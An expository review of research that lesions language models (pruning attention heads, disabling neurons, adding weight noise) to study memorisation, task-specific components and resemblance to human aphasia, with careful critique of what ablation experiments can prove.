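Exact memory of training text seems to be among the first things a model loses when researchers remove its heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* tested this on GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, using passages that the intact models had memorised. A passage counted as memorised if a model, given the first 16, 32 or 50 tokens, continued with exactly the same number of correct tokens. The researchers froze the weights and trained an on/off gate for each head, shutting as many gates as they could without harming the prediction of ordinary text. With 32-token prompts and Wikipedia text as the guide, the results were:

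| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Memorised passages, intact | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Memorised passages, chosen heads removed | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Memorised passages, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| Perplexity, intact | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, chosen heads removed | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
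| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

Pruning reduced exact reproduction by 44 to 94% across all prompt lengths and both texts used to choose the heads, while largely preserving ordinary prediction.

Removing random heads destroyed nearly as much memory as removing the chosen heads in the Pythia models, and apparently more in GPT-2 XL. (The GPT-2 XL counts may be unreliable, because *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* gives identical figures for 729 and 558 randomly removed heads.) So choosing heads carefully mainly protected ordinary prediction and did not identify heads that specialise in memory. Removing either of two different sets of chosen heads also reduced memorisation, which suggests that the ability is spread across much of the attention system.

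Exact reproduction is also a very strict test. One wrong token is enough for failure, as with the long answers tested under weight noise, whereas a few errors hardly affect perplexity. Every passage in the memorised set also began as a success, so the number of successes could only stay the same or fall. Strictness doesn't fully explain the losses, however, because GPT-2 XL lost 94% of its 16-token continuations but only 77% of its 50-token ones. The longer prompt may have helped the model more than the longer continuation hindered it.

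The proposed mechanism involves heads that put more than 95% of their attention on a single token. In the intact GPT-2 XL, heads did this 1.76 times as often on memorised text as on other text, and pruning lowered the ratio to 1.32. Pruning also reduced the top-ranked token's lead over the runner-up from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational, since concentrated attention and high confidence declined together and nobody changed one while holding the other constant. They also did not compare memorised passages with new passages that were equally easy to predict, so the changes may be related to predictability instead of memory.

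### A few heads for arithmetic

Searching for the heads that matter to one ability is slow because large models have so many, such as the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the five most important, a researcher could test the removal of each head in turn, keep the most harmful removal and repeat this until five are gone, which takes 5,120 tests of the model. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed as few as 100 tests in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*.

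Compressed sensing is a method for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are close to zero. Bair and colleagues set the outputs of many randomly chosen heads to zero at once, recorded the score, and repeated this with other random sets. They then assumed that

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y lists the scores, and β₀ is the score with no heads removed. Each row of the table Φ records which heads were missing in one test, with 1 for a missing head and 0 for a working one. The unknown list x gives the effect of removing each head, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. A procedure called the lasso finds values of x that fit the scores while keeping the total size of the effects small, which sets most of them to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative values seem necessary for the task.

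The formula assumes that the effects of different heads add up, which is often false. But when one head can replace another, removing random sets of heads can reveal an effect that single removals miss. In the earlier example, removing head B alone did nothing, but removing it after head A lowered the logit by a further 1.9. If each test removes a random tenth of the heads, A will be missing in about a tenth of the tests without B, so B's average effect will be about 0.19 instead of 0.

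Removing the top five heads for each task caused these losses, in percentage points:

| Model | Mathematical word problems | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 |

The average over four general tests fell by at most 1.3 points without the mathematics heads and at most 3.7 points without the programming heads. Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate abilities in fewer heads, but the Qwen figures don't support this. The largest Qwen model lost the least in mathematics, and the smallest lost the most in programming.

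Each of these results is a single dissociation, so the abilities that suffered most may only have been tested in a harder way. The general tests are multiple choice, whereas the word problems and programming tasks require a long answer that one mistake can ruin. Difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the mathematics result, because removing the heads found with word problems from Llama-3.1-8B also lowered its score on a multiple-choice test of simple arithmetic by 60.2 points. Removing just two of these heads caused most of the damage to the word problems, about 35 points. Other researchers had already identified the same two heads by studying their attention, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The evidence for the programming heads is weaker, because the second programming test also required written code.

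Bair and colleagues also found heads that were important for many tasks and left them out of the task-specific sets, so the remaining heads are specific partly because of this selection. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one head from the second layer lowered scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. The damaged model often repeated a single sentence of its solution to a word problem, and it answered every question in one programming set with the same function for recognising prime numbers.

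In the two smaller Llama models, removing one head lowered scores on questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to about 25%, the level of guessing. Scores on MMLU, which covers many harmless subjects in the same four-option format, fell too, but the other general tests were unaffected. Bair and colleagues suspect that the head handles four-option questions rather than knowledge of hazardous topics. If they had tested only those topics, they might have concluded that the head contained the knowledge.

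### Neurons for language and reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a much broader test, using feed-forward neurons instead of heads. They chose 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For many of the tasks, the choice of brain network is a reasonable guess, because nobody has tested those tasks on people in a scanner.

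Every problem had a twin with a different answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". To find the neurons that mattered for a task, they gave each neuron a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the twin) × slope

The slope measures how strongly the neuron's activation affects the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "the keys" and 1 after "the key", and a slope of 0.4 for choosing "are" over "is". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron with the same activations but no influence on the verb scores 0. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

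They then disabled the neurons identified using one task while the model worked on another, and repeated this for every pair of tasks. Across six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. Each model showed this pattern. The comparison is well controlled because both averages come from disabling neuron sets of the same size, chosen by the same method.

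The ablation method made a large difference to the size of the effect. The main experiments used resample ablation, with each neuron's value taken from the problem's twin. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues repeated the test with mean and zero ablation. Each cell gives the loss in points on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks in the other domains:

| Neurons disabled | Value from the twin | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
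|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods produced the same pattern, but most of the loss disappeared when the neurons' values were replaced with neutral ones. A value from the twin is evidence for the wrong answer, so it can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without the neuron. Mean ablation comes closer to removing the neurons' information, and with this method the model lost no more than 8 points in any domain. The neurons are specific to their domains, but the model can evidently do most of each task without them.

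The separation is weakest for social reasoning. Averaged over the six models, disabling its neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant. The separation also weakened as the sets of disabled neurons grew. Disabling the top 5% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points in other domains. The most important neurons for a task are thus the most specialised, and damage that extends beyond them also affects other domains.

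Similar wording doesn't seem to explain the grouping. Han and colleagues ran the same neuron search on the smallest GPT-2, which solved both twins in fewer than 10% of the reasoning pairs. They found hardly any grouping once they excluded the language tasks. Measures of prompt similarity also recovered the four domains less well than the neurons did. Similar answers are harder to rule out as the cause. The search examined each model just before it answered, so a neuron that simply promotes numbers could rank highly both for arithmetic and for code that prints a number.

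Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for a division within everyday reasoning. If Chicago is north of Ali and he turns around, Chicago is still north of him. The same is true if a painting is north of him, but both people and language models make more mistakes about the painting. Across problem types, Gemma-4-12B's answers correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. They located neurons that respond to a problem's particular content and others that respond to its abstract structure, then disturbed both kinds. They report that the content-sensitive neurons were disproportionately responsible for the model's resemblance to people.

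That result is about how closely the model's reasoning resembles a person's, not how well it reasons. Damage that reduces the resemblance could make the model more accurate, less accurate or erratic. Scrambling the answers in any way would also reduce the resemblance, so to show that content-sensitive neurons have a special role, damaging them must have a larger effect than damaging equally large random sets of neurons.

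### Separate abilities in shared neurons

Removing heads or neurons can damage one ability without the other only if the two abilities use different heads or neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations of 5 and 1. One task uses their sum, 6, and another uses their difference, 4. Removing either neuron changes both results. But changing the activations to 2 and −2 makes the sum 0 and keeps the difference at 4, which damages only the first task even though both tasks use both neurons.

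Saha and colleagues searched for such combinations with three kinds of transformation. The most restrictive kind only sorts existing neurons into groups. A rotation can mix neurons, as in the sum and difference, but keeps the new directions at right angles. A general linear transformation can also stretch and tilt the directions. The researchers trained each transformation so that one group of coordinates, called a subspace, contained enough information for one task and a second group contained enough for another. They then set one subspace to zero while the network was running.

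The ablation experiments used small recurrent networks, which process an input step by step, with 256 units trained on simple decision tasks. In one network, sorting the units gave a double-dissociation index of at most 0.08 for two unrelated tasks. A rotation raised the index to 0.37, and a general transformation raised it to 0.47. With a different activation function, which determines how a unit responds to its input, the index was already 0.59 for individual units. A small design choice such as the activation function can therefore determine whether specialisation is visible in individual units.

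A flexible enough transformation might produce a dissociation from almost anything, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In ten networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the trained transformations gave an average index of 0.26. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching gave 0.0009, and transformations trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01. The index also stayed near zero for pairs of tasks that shared much of their computation.

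The evidence from language models comes from retrieval tests. Saha and colleagues trained transformations to separate syntax from meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, then checked which sentences were close together in each subspace. In the results they highlight, the meaning subspace was 94% less successful than the syntax subspace at finding a sentence with the same grammatical pattern. When they only sorted neurons into groups, the difference was 33%. The paper's abstract says that syntax and meaning dissociate "under subspace ablation", but in the language experiments it reports, nobody removed either subspace to test whether the model still wrote grammatical or sensible text.

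The difference matters because a network can contain information in a form that it doesn't use. In the motion and colour networks, one direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a point.

### Double dissociation without modules

The main objection to inferring separate parts from a double dissociation comes from earlier, smaller networks. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained networks to read words through their meanings. One set of connections led from letters to units that represented features of meaning. A second set, the clean-up connections, moved an imprecise pattern of features towards that of the nearest known word. Concrete words such as "rope" had many more features than abstract words such as "hope".

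Damaging the connections from the letters harmed abstract words more, because concrete words kept enough features for the clean-up connections to restore the rest. Severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more, because those words relied more on clean-up. This double dissociation occurred even though no part of the network was reserved for either kind of word, as both kinds used both sets of connections to different degrees.

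Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined these results in more detail and raised a second problem. He damaged the network repeatedly, removing the same number of connections from the same place but choosing different ones each time. The outcomes varied widely, and some lesions produced a pattern unlike the average. Someone who compares just two damaged networks might therefore find a double dissociation by chance, as might a neuropsychologist who compares two patients.

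Repeated lesions and matched controls can address the possibility that a pattern of losses arose by chance. If damaging the chosen set produces the pattern every time, and damaging a hundred random sets of the same size rarely does, chance is an implausible explanation. Bullinaria and Chater (1995), in *Connectionist Modelling*, also argued that chance dissociations are mainly a problem in small networks, where a few connections can matter a lot. The effects of damage spread over many units tend to average out.

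By this standard, Han and colleagues have the strongest case. They disabled more than a thousand neurons at a time, tested about 2,000 ordered pairs of tasks, and found the same pattern in six models. Bair and colleagues removed only five heads, and repeated searches often gave different results. With 100 tests, their method recovered on average a third of the five heads that ranked highest when removed one at a time. For swearing in two of the Qwen models, the standard deviation of the loss across searches was about 30 points. The two arithmetic heads are an exception, since independent methods found both. Ma and colleagues used random heads as a control, but their two models gave conflicting results on whether retrieval and recall are separate. Saha and colleagues had thorough controls for the recurrent networks, which are not language models.

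Repeating an experiment can't answer the objection from *Deep Dyslexia*, because the double dissociation there was a stable effect of where the damage fell. Answering it requires either evidence about what the damaged parts do or side effects too small to come from damage to a shared stage of processing. There is some evidence of the first kind for the arithmetic heads, since other researchers had studied which numbers they read. There is evidence of the second kind for the language neurons of Han and colleagues. Across the six models, disabling these neurons lowered performance by 20 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point elsewhere. But for physical reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, mean ablation lowered performance by 1.8 points within the domain and 0.6 points outside it. Damage to a stage that all the domains share, but physical problems use somewhat more, could easily produce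 a difference of that size.

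## Damaged models compared with people with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Clinicians classify it by its symptoms. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small grammatical words, but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but they say little of substance, use wrong words and sounds, and understand others poorly. Anomic aphasia is usually milder and mainly makes it hard to find words, while conduction aphasia makes it particularly hard to repeat what one hears.

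An accuracy score doesn't show what kinds of errors a damaged model makes. Suppose removing either of two sets of heads lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 50%. One damaged model might write fragments with no grammar, and the other long, well-formed sentences that mean nothing. These errors would suggest that the two lesions disrupted different abilities. Several groups have therefore scored damaged models with tests designed for patients, or compared their output with AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without aphasia. They want the damaged model to make the same kinds of errors as a patient. Li and colleagues didn't need this similarity when they used pruned copies of GPT-2 to sort dementia transcripts.

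Hinton and Shallice set the precedent for this comparison in 1991, when they damaged a small network that worked out the meanings of written words. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder, may read "cat" as "dog", which is related in meaning, or as "cot", which looks similar. A single lesion to the network could cause both kinds of error, so a patient who makes both need not have two separate injuries. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, point out that researchers built these early networks to model particular human abilities. Nobody designed today's language models for that purpose, so a resemblance to patients would be more surprising in them.

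Researchers disagree about whether damaged language models resemble people with aphasia. Yifan Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that damaging selected parts of a model produces declines like those in Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia (*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*). Roll and colleagues damaged parts of every type without selecting them, and found symptom patterns largely unlike those of patients.

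### Choosing what to damage

Wang and colleagues used two open models with the same tokenizer and training text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, and OLMo has ordinary feed-forward blocks. They damaged whole experts in OLMoE and feed-forward neurons in OLMo.

To find the units linked to Broca's aphasia, they trained a copy of each model on 313 speech samples from people with that condition. They trained another copy on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's aphasia. For every weight w, they added up this quantity over the training steps:

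importance = sum over steps of | g · w |

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight. A unit's score is the sum of its weights' scores. They then returned to the original model and disabled the highest-scoring units, either by setting their output to zero or by replacing their weights with random numbers. The top 2% in OLMoE is about 20 of its 1,024 experts.

Wang and colleagues tested the damaged models on text versions of items from the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. The results combine into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. They report that disabling the selected units caused more systematic, aphasia-like declines than disabling the same number of random units, and that the effects were more localised in the mixture-of-experts model.

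The selection favours this result, but only indirectly. Like the gradient scores for heads, this score estimates the size of an effect but not its direction, so deleting a high-scoring unit could make patients' words either more or less likely. The method therefore selects units that strongly affect the prediction of this kind of text, whether or not their loss makes a model talk like a patient. Many of those units probably matter just as much for predicting healthy speech.

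Disabling generally important units would do more harm than disabling random ones on almost any language test. The difference may be especially large in OLMoE, which uses only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so a random expert may hardly be in use. A better control would rank units in the same way using healthy speakers' transcripts. To show that the two aphasia types involve different units, the experiment would also need to find a double dissociation, though Plaut has objected that networks without separate modules can produce one.

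The Aphasia Quotient measures severity, so it can't show which type of aphasia a model resembles. A model that wrote nothing would score close to 0. Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell Broca-like from Wernicke-like sentences, but they used it to check the copies that had learned to imitate patients, not the damaged models.

Wang and others introduced a method in 2025 that has a related weakness. It sets the most influential 1% of weights in a matrix to zero, then labels the damage by which patient group's transcripts the model's output most resembles. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the procedure in 12 combinations of model and task. By its own measure, the 2025 method produced the intended type of aphasia in 15 of 48 cases. But a classifier that could also label output as garbled machine text gave that label to 35 of the 47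 answers that were long enough to score. One lesion meant to produce Wernicke's aphasia made Pythia-1.4B repeat a string of capital letters.

The resemblance measure always returns the nearest patient group, however distant, and it matched even the undamaged Pythia-1.4B's story to Broca's aphasia.

### Searching for an aphasic answer

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* trained its classifier on AphasiaBank transcripts and 259 garbled model outputs so that it would not mistake garbled text for aphasia. The classifier sorts a text into one of five classes: healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, conduction or anomic aphasia, and machine failure. It correctly classified 83.3% of the transcripts left out of its training.

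They used the classifier to search for harmful sets of heads in 11 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. For a target such as Broca's aphasia, the search has three steps:

1. Remove each head alone and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then considers Broca's aphasia.
2. Remove the top-ranked heads together, adding more until the probability exceeds 0.5.
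3. Put heads back for as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, where the targets were Broca's, Wernicke's or any type of aphasia. The lesions ranged from one head to 578. With 101 of its 1,600 heads removed, Llama-2-13B-chat produced "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me" in response to a request for the Cinderella story. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label on 90% of the answers from the older damaged models.

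Of the 4,600 heads in the lesions, 4,484 were necessary, meaning that leaving out that head alone made the answer miss the target. As the researchers acknowledge, this follows mostly from the search itself. The third step ends only when no further head can be put back without the probability falling to 0.5 or below. Similarly, if someone removes identical coins from a pile until it weighs just over 500 grams, every remaining coin is needed to keep it above that weight. The result is therefore weak evidence of a tightly connected circuit.

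In seven lesions, the third step never finished or never ran, so the result was not guaranteed. In those seven, 91 to 99% of the heads were still necessary. But nearly any disturbance could stop a lesion from producing the intended type of answer. This happened in 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions when the researchers removed a random direction, unrelated to the missing heads, from the residual stream.

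Another test restored one missing head's normal output while the model read the prompt. This ended the aphasia-like answer for 3,579 of the 4,600 heads, but the classifier labelled 80% of the new answers machine failures and only 13% healthy speech. The aphasia-like answers therefore seem to arise by chance, under narrow conditions, among many kinds of garbled output.

The answers to new prompts support this. Across the other narrative task and five general prompts, such as one about a first job, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia has it whatever the topic. The damage did still impair the models on other tasks. They answered a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions correctly, compared with 8.5 when intact.

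One likely reason for the mismatch is that a search could generate up to 15,000 answers, some of which will resemble a patient's speech by chance. The classifier also seems biased toward labeling short answers as Broca's aphasia. One successful lesion made Pythia-6.9B answer the sandwich question with "You have to ask for it!", a complete and grammatical sentence.

The lesions did not separate the two types of aphasia either. For the same model and task, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. In total, they shared about three times as many heads as expected by chance. The paper describes this as entanglement between the two types, but a simpler explanation may be that both rankings mostly reflect how badly removing a head disrupts the answer.

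The researchers had more success with steering, which does not damage the model. They averaged a model's activations on patients' transcripts, subtracted the average for healthy speakers, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model wrote. The classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions of the same models. The models can evidently write text that resembles patients' speech, but because the added vector comes from that speech, this is closer to imitation than to breakdown.

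### Damaging every part in turn

Roll and colleagues set 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights to zero in one matrix of one layer at a time, without searching for any particular outcome. They tested seven types of matrix in each layer. Four belong to attention (query, key, value and output) and three to the feed-forward block. The feed-forward matrices are an "up" matrix that expands the input, a "gate" that controls how much of each expanded value gets through, and a "down" matrix that returns the result to the original size.

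Roll and colleagues damaged five open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. The models produced 112,426 outputs in response to 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted for text. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each output for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, drifting off topic and getting stuck on a phrase. The researchers scored 6,000 AphasiaBank samples in the same way, 1,000 from each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

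At least one symptom appeared in almost the same share of outputs after attention damage (56.8%) as after feed-forward damage (59.4%). The mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage caused relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. Problems with word forms are classed as phonological in the battery, meaning related to speech sounds, although these models produce only written text.

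To measure the difference in symptoms, Roll and colleagues squared the gap between the two rates for each symptom, added the squares and took the square root. The result was 3.73 percentage points, the same as if one symptom differed by that much and the others were equal. It rose to 8.05 points when they deleted whole matrices. The difference was small but had the same overall direction in all five models and on 18 of the 20 prompts. It also appeared with two other scoring methods, though the results for some individual symptoms varied by method.

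Damage to early layers mainly caused problems with grammar and meaning, while damage to layers somewhat past the middle caused more problems with word forms and fluency. This may be because by that point the model has largely determined the content of its output, but not all the pieces of words.

Between them, the damaged models showed every symptom that Roll and colleagues evaluated. However, the total number of symptoms, their proportions and the tendency of certain symptoms to occur together differed greatly from those in patients. Some lesions were closer to one type of aphasia than to another, but even the closest type could be a poor match. This partly agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues.

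Roll and colleagues conclude that patterns of human symptoms depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and don't arise automatically in any damaged language system. Their results are evidence against an automatic resemblance, but the mismatch could also reflect differences in the damage. Strokes follow the brain's blood vessels and can destroy several neighbouring areas at once, whereas the lesions in the models removed random weights from one matrix. Many patients have also had months or years to recover, while the models were not retrained. Damage more like a stroke might or might not produce a closer match.

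Larger models were harder to impair in this way. At 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, which agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that models can lose a whole layer and still make mostly the same predictions. Damaging pairs of components had little effect. Symptoms appeared only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers together. Setting 25% of the gate weights to zero made 41% of answers fall into repetitive loops, compared with 2% for the key weights.

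Training a model to follow instructions also reduced the number of symptoms by 81%, but left their proportions similar. The number of symptoms a lesion causes therefore depends heavily on the model's size and training. A layer-by-layer map of symptoms in a billion-parameter model doesn't necessarily apply to a much larger one.

### Which pictures are hard to name

All these comparisons look at how often each kind of error occurs, so a model could match a patient's proportions exactly while making its errors on different words. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, therefore compared errors picture by picture. They used the Philadelphia Naming Test, a set of 175 drawings of objects, and records from 88 people with aphasia after a stroke, most of whom had taken the test many times.

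Yang and colleagues used LLaVA 1.6, a model that can answer questions about images and has 13 billion parameters in its language component. They added multiplicative noise to one of its 40 layers at a time, varying the share of the layer's units affected from 10 to 100% and σ from 1.1 to 2.0. This noise is much stronger than in most earlier experiments. About 18% of the affected weights change sign at a σ of 1.1, and about 31% do at 2.0. Yang and colleagues repeated everything with 50 sets of random draws, which gave about 37 million naming attempts in total.

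For each picture, they calculated how often the patients gave each type of response and how often the noisy model did. They then measured whether the two orderings of the pictures agreed, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order:

| Response | Example for a picture of a cat | Correlation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" | 0.50 | Match |
| Related in meaning | "dog" | 0.32 | Match |
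| Related in meaning and sound | "rat" | 0.41 | Match |
| Unrelated word | "chair" | 0.44 | Match |
| No response | none | 0.42 | Uncertain |
| Invented word that resembles the target | "cag" | 0.35 | Uncertain |
| Real word that only sounds similar | "mat" | 0.11 | No match |
| Invented word unlike the target | "blick" | 0.08 | No match |

Correlations were statistically significant for six of the eight categories, though one of the six is the rate of correct answers. They were moderate, with about 10 to 25% shared variation. Without noise, the correlation for correct answers was only 0.13, so the intact model's lower accuracy on the same pictures doesn't fully explain the resemblance.

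Yang and colleagues based their predictions on a stage of speech that LLaVA lacks. In a widely used theory, a person first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA also has to choose among competing words, but it writes pieces of text and never assembles sounds. If human speech has these two stages, the damaged model should share patients' difficulties with choosing words but not their difficulties with sounds. An advantage of this design over studies of patients is that researchers can inspect the model and establish what it was built to do.

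Invented words that resemble the target don't fit this boundary neatly. They are also errors of sound, and the theory assigns them to the second stage, yet the model matched people on them. Yang and colleagues propose that some pictures evoke a weak or ambiguous meaning, which leads both people and the model to produce garbled output. That is plausible, but they had made no firm prediction for this category and offered the explanation after the result.

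The gap between the categories is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 0.17 to 0.46 for errors of meaning and from −0.04 to 0.26 for similar-sounding words. When the noise was in layer 19, the correlation for similar-sounding words reached 0.27. With 175 pictures, a value that high would occur by chance about three times in 10,000, or roughly once in 80 when choosing the best of 40 layers. That correlation is also as high as the best one for correct answers in the four other models tested, which the researchers count as a match.

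### Error frequency and difficulty

Yang and colleagues argue that the missing correlation for similar-sounding words is not simply a result of too few errors. Rare errors are hard to compare picture by picture, because a few chance events can change the order. But similar-sounding words made up 6.3% of responses, and two rarer types of error did match. Errors of meaning made up 2.7% of responses, and errors related in both meaning and sound made up 1.5%.

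However, these seem to be the rates for the model, and the patients' data have to be reliable too. Measurement error shrinks a correlation as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in patients × reliability in the model)

Reliability is 1 when repeating the measurement ranks the pictures in the same order. For the model, it was above 0.998. Yang and colleagues take this as proof that the lack of correlation is real, but it doesn't measure the patients' reliability. If the patients' reliability for similar-sounding errors were only 0.2, a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as about 0.18. Splitting the 88 patients into two groups and comparing their errors on each picture would show whether low reliability is a problem.

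Overall difficulty is another possible explanation for the correlations. Patients named the stethoscope correctly only 16% of the time, and the noisy model 24%. When a picture is hard for both, several types of error can become more common in both, which would produce correlations even if they fail for different reasons. Yang and colleagues use overall difficulty to explain the match for invented words, and it could explain the other matches too.

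Errors involving similar-sounding words could be an exception. Short words such as "cat" have many close neighbours in sound, while "stethoscope" has practically none, so patients' errors of this type may not increase with difficulty. The model's errors could then fail to match theirs. That would confirm that how a word sounds affects which errors people make, but it wouldn't show that speech has two separate stages. A stricter comparison would use only failed attempts and test whether the same pictures produce the same kinds of error in patients and the model. In the available evidence, the patients' most common error on a picture never matched the model's, except when both failed to respond.

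### The same model in different software

Yang and colleagues also tested four other image-reading models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using a second version of their software. The models' rates of correct answers correlated with the patients' at 0.21 to 0.27, but only one or two of the eight categories matched in each model. The original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA also matched in very few categories when they ran it through the second version, so these results don't show that only a larger model reproduces the full pattern.

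So the pattern of six matches and two failures depends on something in the procedure, and so far the full pattern comes from one model run in one way. The second version used different code to run the models and combined the results differently. Its damaged models mostly gave unrelated words, and several other types of error almost disappeared. In one passage, the paper says this comparison shows that a 13-billion-parameter model is necessary, but its supplement rightly says that the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of the software.

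LLaVA differs from a human brain in many ways, including how it recognises pictures, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains why their errors don't match. For example, the patients named a drawing of an iron correctly about half the time, whereas the noisy model usually failed to recognise it and was right less than 1% of the time. A stronger test would change only the component thought to be missing. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a module trained on speech sounds to a model like LLaVA. If their account is right, the damaged model should then begin to make similar-sounding errors on the same pictures as patients.

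## What a damage experiment can and cannot prove

Even when researchers accurately measure how removing a part changes a model's score, they can draw the wrong conclusion about that part. A level score does not prove that the model did not need the part, and a sharp drop does not prove that the part performed the task, though researchers often draw these conclusions.

### When the score does not fall

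Suppose a researcher removes one head from a model that answers 90% of a set of grammar questions correctly, and the score stays at 90%. There are at least five possible explanations, and a further experiment can test each one:

| Explanation | Further experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The head is idle | Remove it on varied text, alone and with other heads | Log-probabilities stay the same throughout |
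| Another part supplies the same information | Remove both parts | The joint loss is much larger than the two separate losses added together |
| Later parts compensate (self-repair) | Compare what they add with and without the head, then hold them at their normal values | Their contributions change, and holding them fixed exposes the loss |
| The questions are too easy | Use harder questions | The score falls on the harder questions |
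| Accuracy hides the loss | Record the log-probability of each correct answer | It falls while accuracy stays level |

The last two explanations are easy to confuse. Suppose the head links a verb to a distant subject. In "The keys are", the subject is next to the verb, so the model can choose "are" without the head, and even the log-probability may not change. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the model needs the head to match the verb to "keys" instead of "cabinet". A harder sentence like this one might reveal the head's role, but a more sensitive score on the first sentence would not.

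Joint removal also can't distinguish a duplicate from self-repair, because removing both parts causes a large loss in either case. A duplicate supplies the same information whether or not the first part is present, whereas a part that compensates changes its output when the first is missing.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains that removing one component at a time misses duplicates because of how ablation defines a cause. Under this definition, which goes back to the philosopher David Hume, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If a door has two bolts, drawing only one leaves it shut, so neither bolt counts as a cause, even though together they keep the door shut.

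*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) deals with this by measuring each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with other heads already missing. On the Mary and John sentences in the smallest GPT-2, this method scored between 0.94 and 0.97 at identifying backup heads, compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for single removals. The results were similar with four replacement values.

Mueller also describes a less obvious reason why removing a head may not change the answer. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, head A may change the output of head B, and head B may affect the answer, yet the answer may stay the same when head A is removed.

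Measuring the effect on an internal part instead of the final answer can reveal such links. Earlier work on Pythia-70M found a feature (a pattern of activity across neurons) that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but found nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature itself, and found features earlier in the model that respond to particular numbers, to sequences of numbers and to increasing sequences.

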